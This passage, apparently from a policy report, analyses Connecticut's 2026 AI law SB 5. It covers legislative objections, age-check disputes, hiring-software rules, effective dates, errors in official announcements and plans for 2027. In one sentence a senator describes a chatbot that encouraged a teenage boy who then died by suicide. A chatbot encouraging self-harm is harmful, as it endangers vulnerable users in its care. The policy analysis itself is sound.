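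Martin Looney, the Senate president, replied that history would "not look with favor on those who say that we should wait". Two House Republicans made similar arguments. Christie Carpino of Cromwell said she wanted federal action ("I can't believe I'm saying this") but thought doing nothing would be a disservice to residents. Hoxha said he did not want to wait for the federal government, the state government, regulators or the free market.

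Carpino's position shows why this objection lost the bill few votes. A legislator could prefer a federal law and still vote for a state one as long as Congress had not passed anything, and Harding voted for the bill on those terms despite his speech.

NetChoice, the trade group for internet companies, told the General Law Committee that SB 5 would add to an "unsustainable patchwork" of state laws, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), a summary of the testimony on the bill. A patchwork burdens companies more when the laws differ more. Nick Menapace, a House Democrat, told the committee that Connecticut's approach was consistent with work in New York and Vermont. Cicarella said in the Senate that the chatbot rules followed steps other states had taken, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate passes sweeping online‑safety bill setting state rules for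 AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the debate.

### Definitions that critics called too broad

Sampson also criticized the bill's definitions as too broad, according to Citizen Portal. Technology companies had been saying the same since the March hearing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) told the committee that the draft would create "an unworkable regulatory framework" and objected to its definitions of a foundation model, a frontier developer and an AI companion. In a separate statement, CCIA warned that the bill could cover customer service chats, productivity software and safety tools.

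The Connecticut AI Alliance, a group of universities and their partners, supported the bill but had a similar worry. It asked lawmakers to make sure the definition of "frontier developer" did not accidentally include academic researchers or small startups.

Lawmakers answered part of this criticism in the bill's text. The final version exempts most customer service chatbots from the companion rules and excludes word processors, spreadsheets and email from the rules on hiring software. The computing threshold for frontier developers is so high that few universities or startups are likely to reach it.

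Critics had a stronger case against the broadly worded subscription rule. NetChoice (2026) still opposed the bill after the changes and asked Lamont on May 6 to veto it. It argued that the Senate's amendment had "reorganized and expanded" the bill, and it called the bill's requirements "duplicative and unconstitutional".

Brad Murray of AFT, a teachers' union, praised the committee's work on defining "substantial factor", the test that decides whether the hiring rules cover a program. But the New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association (NECTA) thought the term was too vague and wanted the rules to apply only when no person oversaw the decision. NECTA's version would have been clearer, but employers could have avoided the rules by having someone approve the program's choices.

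### The business objections

Hwang voted against the bill and told the Senate that the state "may be creating a roadblock that hampers business success". In the House, Tina Courpas of Greenwich also voted no. She was concerned that the bill "restrains innovation" and said Connecticut needed to compete with other states.

CBIA, the state's main business lobby, supported part of the bill. In March its vice president, Chris Davis, praised the AI academy and other workforce programs but called the rules for companies duplicative and burdensome. He argued that state law already protected workers from discrimination. CBIA asked for narrower definitions, more time to comply and exemptions for small businesses.

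After the Senate vote, CBIA's *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026) called SB 5 one of the most far-reaching AI packages any state legislature had considered. It said the hiring rules would impose "costly new compliance obligations" and create new legal risk for employers, but it did not ask the House to reject the bill.

CBIA's own summary also suggested that most of the bill would not affect its typical members. CBIA told them that the frontier rules applied to a narrow group of developers, the companion rules mainly affected consumer platforms, and the social media rules did not target ordinary business websites. Its main remaining complaint was about the hiring rules.

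CBIA overstated how much those rules cover. It called their definition "intentionally broad" and listed scheduling algorithms among the tools they might cover, although the adopted text excludes scheduling decisions. But its warning about résumé screening and ranking software was accurate, because the rules apply directly to those tools.

### Why some Republicans thought small businesses were safe

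CT Mirror reported that several House Republicans said lawmakers had addressed many of their concerns about small businesses. The hiring rules in the adopted text partly support that claim. Employers and their trade groups got some of the specific changes they had requested at the March hearing.

| Request | Who made it | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| No right to opt out of the software | American Staffing Association | Granted |
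| No notice after a decision | American Staffing Association | Granted |
| Time to fix violations | NECTA | Attorney general may allow 60 days, for violations through 2027 |
| Cover only decisions without human oversight | NECTA | Rejected |
| Exempt small businesses | CBIA | Rejected |

Small businesses keep some responsibility when an outside vendor uses AI in hiring, although lawmakers also said they would not be liable, according to Keating. For example, a restaurant might hire cooks through a job site whose software ranks the applicants, with the ranking a substantial factor in its choice. The site must give the restaurant the information for a notice, and the restaurant must send the notice unless the site agrees by contract to do so. If the ranking discriminates against older cooks, the restaurant cannot use the software as a defense.

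The restaurant would still have much less to do than under a bill that let every rejected applicant appeal, and it would have until October 2027 to prepare. Scott Dolch of the Connecticut Restaurant and Hospitality Association had given the committee examples of how the earlier draft could affect a small restaurant.

Some employers objected to any new hiring rules. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, said many of its members already used software to screen applicants. It saw "no evident reason" for the rules and said they would add costs for organizations already short of staff and money.

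Labor unions had asked for stricter rules. Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, wanted employers to complete an impact assessment before using hiring software and to have a person review every AI decision. He also wanted workers to be able to sue. The adopted hiring rules include none of these provisions, but no Democrat voted against the bill for that reason.

### Whether the rules for minors can work

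Bill Buckbee, a Republican from New Milford, made the best-known criticism of the rules for minors. "It feels more like theater that we're trying to do something for these kids," he told the House. He thought the state could do little to regulate the internet. He also said he had used AI to write the questions he asked that day. He did not object to AI companions themselves, which he said could help lonely older people who "need somebody to talk to".

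Some younger users shared his doubts in February, when the committee heard HB 5037, Lamont's social media bill. They thought the rules would not work, according to Craven (2026) in *Know what your kids watch on social media?*.

Supporters mostly replied that the danger was too serious to ignore. Senator Saud Anwar described a teenage boy who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. Carpino said voting no and hoping for the best would not protect anyone. These were good reasons to want rules, but they did not address Buckbee's doubt about whether the bill's rules would work.

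His criticism fits some of the rules better than others. A teenager may avoid the companion rules for minors by giving a false birth date, but not the suicide protocol, which covers users of every age. To enforce it, the state only has to check what a limited number of companies have built, not control the whole internet.

### Parents' authority

Sampson said the bill risked interfering with parents' right to make decisions for their children. Opponents of HB 5037 had said the same about its social media rules, which became part of SB 5.

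Lamont and his allies presented those rules as a way to give parents more control. In May 2025, Lamont said of an earlier social media bill that it made sense for parents to "have control over those under the age of 18", according to CT Mirror. Family Institute of Connecticut Action, a socially conservative group, also supported HB 5037. The group cited growing concern about young people's mental health in *Testimony of Leslie Wolfgang* (Wolfgang, 2026).

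The supporters had the better argument about the social media rules. SB 5 lets parents allow personalized feeds and change the one-hour limit, so they can override the state's defaults. Those defaults still apply if parents do nothing, which may be what Sampson disliked. The chatbot rules leave less to parents because they require the company to prevent certain behavior instead of setting a default that parents can change.

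### The dispute over age checks

Privacy and digital rights groups warned about checking every user's age under the social media rules from HB 5037. Their argument applies much less directly to the chatbot rules.

HB 5037 would generally have required platforms to verify a user's age before showing a feed chosen by a personalized algorithm, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). For minors, platforms would also have needed a parent's permission. Adults who wanted such a feed would therefore have had to verify their age too. Platforms would also have had to determine which users lived in Connecticut, WSHU (2026) reported.

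A 2025 CT Mirror opinion piece on the earlier social media bill said adults would have to either "hand over personal data just to engage in protected online speech" or leave the platform. It also said that judges had blocked similar laws in Arkansas, California and Utah.

Industry groups also objected. In January 2026, the trade group Chamber of Progress said in *Oppose HB 5307* that the bill would push platforms to collect more sensitive data and that its default restrictions might harm vulnerable young people.

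Lawmakers relied on the requirement to delete the data afterward. In *HB 05037* (Corby, 2026), a trade association of 35 companies that sell age checks instead told the committee that its members' technology was anonymous and protected privacy. For example, an outside company can check a user's age and tell the platform only whether the user is an adult. The platform then never sees an identity document, but the user still has to trust the outside company. The association said it was politically neutral, although its members stood to gain customers from the bill.

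The adopted text requires only reasonable methods of determining users' ages, which is less demanding than "age verification" suggests. A platform might estimate ages without asking everyone for a document. But the bill's supporters also used the stronger language, with the Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) saying in June that platforms "must verify user ages".

The privacy groups also had a point about adults, who may have to prove their age to avoid the daily health warning.

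Although SB 5 does not require age checks for AI companions, CCIA argued that companies might need them anyway to show compliance with the rules for minors. That is plausible, because a company is safer if it can show why it believed a user was an adult. But a company could avoid the checks by giving everyone the version that is safe for minors.

Buckbee's objection and the privacy groups' objection are hard to satisfy together, because stricter age checks would let fewer minors through but require more data about everyone. Lawmakers chose looser checks, which would protect adults' privacy but let more teenagers get around the limits.

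### The claim of "heavy Republican opposition"

Across the two chambers, 39 of 60 Republicans voted for the bill. IBTimes UK described it in a headline as a ban on AI sex chatbots for minors and said lawmakers had passed it "Despite Heavy Republican Opposition", but the article under that headline said Republican opposition was limited.

The opponents' stated reasons fit the headline even less well. Sampson opposed the whole bill, saying that the issue was a national matter and that the bill would burden business. Hwang and Courpas worried about business and innovation. Of the opponents whom CT Mirror and Keating quoted, only Buckbee singled out the rules for minors, and he objected that they would not work, not that they were too strict. The two accounts don't include reasons for the other 17 Republicans who voted no, some of whom may have disliked the chatbot rules.

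Technology trade groups raised the more detailed objections to the chatbot rules, criticizing the definition of an AI companion and the pressure to check users' ages. Outside the technology industry, the hiring rules were less popular than the chatbot rules. The Connecticut Hospital Association supported protecting minors from chatbots but called the hiring rules in the March draft unworkable.

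## Signing, first effective dates and the federal response

Governor Lamont signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026, according to the bill's official history from the Connecticut General Assembly. The bill had become Public Act 26-15 on May 11 and was sent to him on May 14. Some law firms give May 29 as the signing date, but the official history is more authoritative.

The public ceremony on June 2 added to the confusion about the signing date. The day before, the Connecticut Senate Democrats' advisory *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026) announced that Lamont "will sign" the act at the Hartford Applied AI Center. He had already signed it six days earlier. The date matters only for the few sections that took effect on signing, such as the one on the University of Connecticut's study of AI and jobs.

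### What Lamont, Tong and Maroney said

Lamont said "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C." and that it was "time for the states to take action" in the press release for the ceremony, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026). In 2024 he had wanted states to act together, and as late as January 2026 he still preferred national standards.

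Lamont's position had changed, but less than the quotation suggests. He was talking about digital tools and parents' control over them, and he began by accusing social media companies of addicting children. He did not say that Connecticut could no longer wait for federal rules on hiring software, though he praised the law for "ensuring workers are being treated fairly". Connecticut was also not acting alone on companion chatbots, which New York and California had already regulated.

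SB 5 applies whether or not neighboring states pass similar laws, unlike the compromise that business groups proposed in 2024. Its closest step to joint action is an instruction to ask other states about a shared regulatory sandbox.

Lamont also said he supported this bill after opposing the earlier ones because he had realized that the federal government and social media companies were doing little, according to WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media*. That can only be part of the reason, because Congress had done no more when he threatened to veto the 2024 and 2025 bills.

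Attorney General William Tong was harsher about the industry. "Connecticut is done waiting for the tech elites and Washington," he said, and he accused technology companies of knowingly selling addictive products. He called the law "an important first step" toward containing AI's risks.

SB 5 makes employers tell applicants about the hiring software they use, but nobody has to check it for bias. Maroney therefore overstated the law's effect when he said it "shields residents from potential bias in the hiring process". Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff described the hiring rules more accurately when he said that workers would know when AI was making decisions about their careers.

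Maroney also told WSHU that 70% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot in the past month. He may have been thinking of the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, which found that a similar share had used one at least once.

The official announcements contained mistakes. The governor's press release said the law "establishes an AI regulatory sandbox program", but the law only orders a plan for one. The Senate Democrats' advisory reversed the hours of the limit on notifications to minors, making it seem to apply during the day instead of at night.

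### What started on October 1

Several of SB 5's rules for companies took effect on October 1, 2026, including those on AI subscriptions, AI-made content, whistleblowers at frontier developers and layoff disclosures. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI*, the layoff rule covers only mass layoffs and plant closings as federal law defines them, so a company that replaces five bookkeepers with software does not have to report it.

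Maroney's privacy bill, SB 4, started the same day. It had still been waiting for a House vote when SB 5 passed, but it became law as Public Act 26-64, so keeping the two bills separate did not cost him either one. SB 4:

- limits *surveillance pricing*, in which a business uses personal data to set prices, and requires businesses to disclose the practice
- makes companies post signs where they use facial recognition
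- gives people control over the genetic data they send to consumer testing companies
- bans the sale of a consumer's precise location
- requires data brokers to register with the Department of Consumer Protection by January 1, 2027

Some of these rules also affect AI systems. For example, a store that uses AI to set a different price for each customer has no special duty under SB 5 but may have to disclose the practice under SB 4.

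### Tong's guidance and its dates

On September 16, Connecticut Attorney General Tong's office published advice titled *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026). The office told consumers that they would gain new rights "beginning October 1, 2026" and then listed requirements in SB 5, most of which start later.

| Tong's announcement | Text of SB 5 |
|---|---|
| Companies that offer chatbots to children need a protocol for self-harm | Starts January 1, 2027, and covers users of every age |
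| Chatbots may not have romantic or sexual interactions with children | Starts January 1, 2027, and requires safeguards that meet industry standards |
| Employers must give written notice when AI helps make an employment decision | Applies to software deployed on or after October 1, 2027 |
| Employers may not use AI to discriminate | Since October 1, 2026, using the software is no defense to a discrimination complaint |

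The drafting of SB 5 may explain the mistake about employers. The section on written notices is labeled "Effective October 1, 2026", but its text applies only to employers that deploy the software at least a year later. The chatbot sections are labeled January 1, 2027, so this explanation does not work for them.

These errors could mislead the people the guidance was meant to help. A job applicant who received no notice in November 2026 might think an employer had broken the law. A parent might assume that a child's chatbot already had the required safeguards.

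The announcement also warned, correctly, that Connecticut's privacy law has revenue thresholds and exempts some industries. But SB 5's hiring rules have no revenue threshold. A small employer that read about both laws in the announcement could wrongly conclude that it was exempt from both.

The list left out some rules that started on October 1, including the subscription notices and the layoff disclosures, so companies are better off relying on the act itself.

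### Enforcement so far

Tong does not seem to have announced any enforcement action under SB 5 by early December 2026, which is unsurprising because the rules for companion chatbots and the hiring notices had not started. The sandbox was further off, since the economic development department does not have to begin planning it until July 2027.

Tong can also act against companies under older laws. In a February memorandum, he explained how existing law applies to AI in tenant screening, hiring, lending, insurance claims and targeted advertising, according to National Law Review's *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2026). The laws he listed cover civil rights, privacy, unfair trade practices and antitrust.

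This matters most for decisions that SB 5 does not cover. If a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants from mostly Black neighborhoods, Tong may be able to sue under civil rights or consumer law. But he would first have to learn about the problem, and SB 5 does not require lenders to look for it or to disclose that they use AI.

### The federal response

President Trump's December 2025 order had threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Six months later, the Associated Press reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI anyway. Neither the federal government nor an industry group seems to have challenged SB 5 in court by early December 2026.

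The law could still be challenged in court. NetChoice called the bill unconstitutional when it asked Lamont for a veto. The social media rules look most vulnerable, because judges have blocked similar laws in other states. Those rules do not start until January 2028, so opponents have more than a year to sue before companies have to comply.

The order criticized Colorado's original law for its ban on algorithmic discrimination. SB 5 has no such ban, so a federal challenge to it would probably have to rest on different arguments. The order's exception for child-safety laws does not cover lawsuits, however, so it would not protect SB 5's chatbot rules from one.

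Congress could also pass an AI law that adds to Connecticut's rules or replaces them, depending on what it says about state laws. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats in the US Senate were debating how to set AI rules quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). One senator proposed a select committee, a special panel on AI.

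Tong did not expect much help from Washington. In his September announcement, he said it would "fall to states like Connecticut" to keep strengthening their laws.

### The November election

Lamont won a third term on November 3. With about 93% of the expected vote counted, he led his Republican opponent, Ryan Fazio, 58.8% to 41.2%, according to *Lamont wins third term as Connecticut governor, defeating Republican Ryan Fazio* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). Fazio was one of the four state senators who had voted against both the 2025 bill and SB 5.

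Connecticut Daily Intel described a race dominated by affordability and the national political climate, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the AI law. The result meant that the governor who had signed SB 5, and helped write it, would be in office on the law's main start dates.

Democrats also gained seats in the legislature, according to unofficial results described by Larkin (2026) in *Connecticut remains blue amid national blue wave in midterm elections*. Pazniokas (2026) called the Republican losses "stunning" in *CT Dems say blue wave presents opportunities — and challenges*. With a larger majority, Democrats can lose more of their own members' votes and still override a veto, though many may still be unwilling to fight a governor of their own party who has just won easily.

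A lack of money may limit new AI legislation more than a lack of votes. Lamont said after the election that fiscal stability and tax restraint would guide his third term (Udoma, 2026, *CT Gov. Lamont previews third-term agenda*). Many of SB 5's programs already depend on agencies finding money in their existing budgets, so a new AI bill that required more staff could meet resistance even if Lamont liked its aims.

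### Plans for 2027

The working group that SB 5 created is the clearest preparation for the next session. It first met around the start of September, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut’s AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). Maroney leads it with Representative Roland Lemar, a New Haven Democrat, and Vince Wilczynski of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering. CT-N's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group September 14th Meeting* (2026) is a recording of a later meeting, held on September 14.

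Members agreed to review the state's existing AI laws by asking what Connecticut should start, stop and continue doing. The group could therefore recommend adding new rules and repealing ones that do not work. It will have little evidence about SB 5 itself, because its recommendations are due on February 1, 2027, one month after the companion rules start and eight months before the hiring notices do.

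Maroney said the group's goal was to make Connecticut "the leader in responsible AI development". He does not seem to have announced a bill for 2027 or said whether he will try again to pass general rules on algorithmic discrimination.

Those rules are unlikely to return through the working group. Its industry and small-business members can block any recommendation by voting together, and the 2023 group could not agree on duties for private companies. Colorado has since repealed the law that Maroney's supporters could once cite as a model.

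Maroney could still introduce such a bill without the group's support. The 2027 session runs from early January to June 9, which makes it about two months longer than the 2026 session, and legislators face fewer limits on the subjects they can raise. Senator Gary Winfield criticized the removal of the discrimination rules in 2025, and labor unions asked for impact assessments again in 2026, so a new bill would have some support. It would also revive the dispute with businesses that SB 5 largely avoided.

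Duff (2026) made a quite different proposal in *No new data centers in New England until we write the rules*. He called for a halt to new data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, until there are "strict laws on AI and data centers". He wants the halt to cover the whole New England electricity grid. Connecticut could not impose this alone, because the grid also serves neighboring states.
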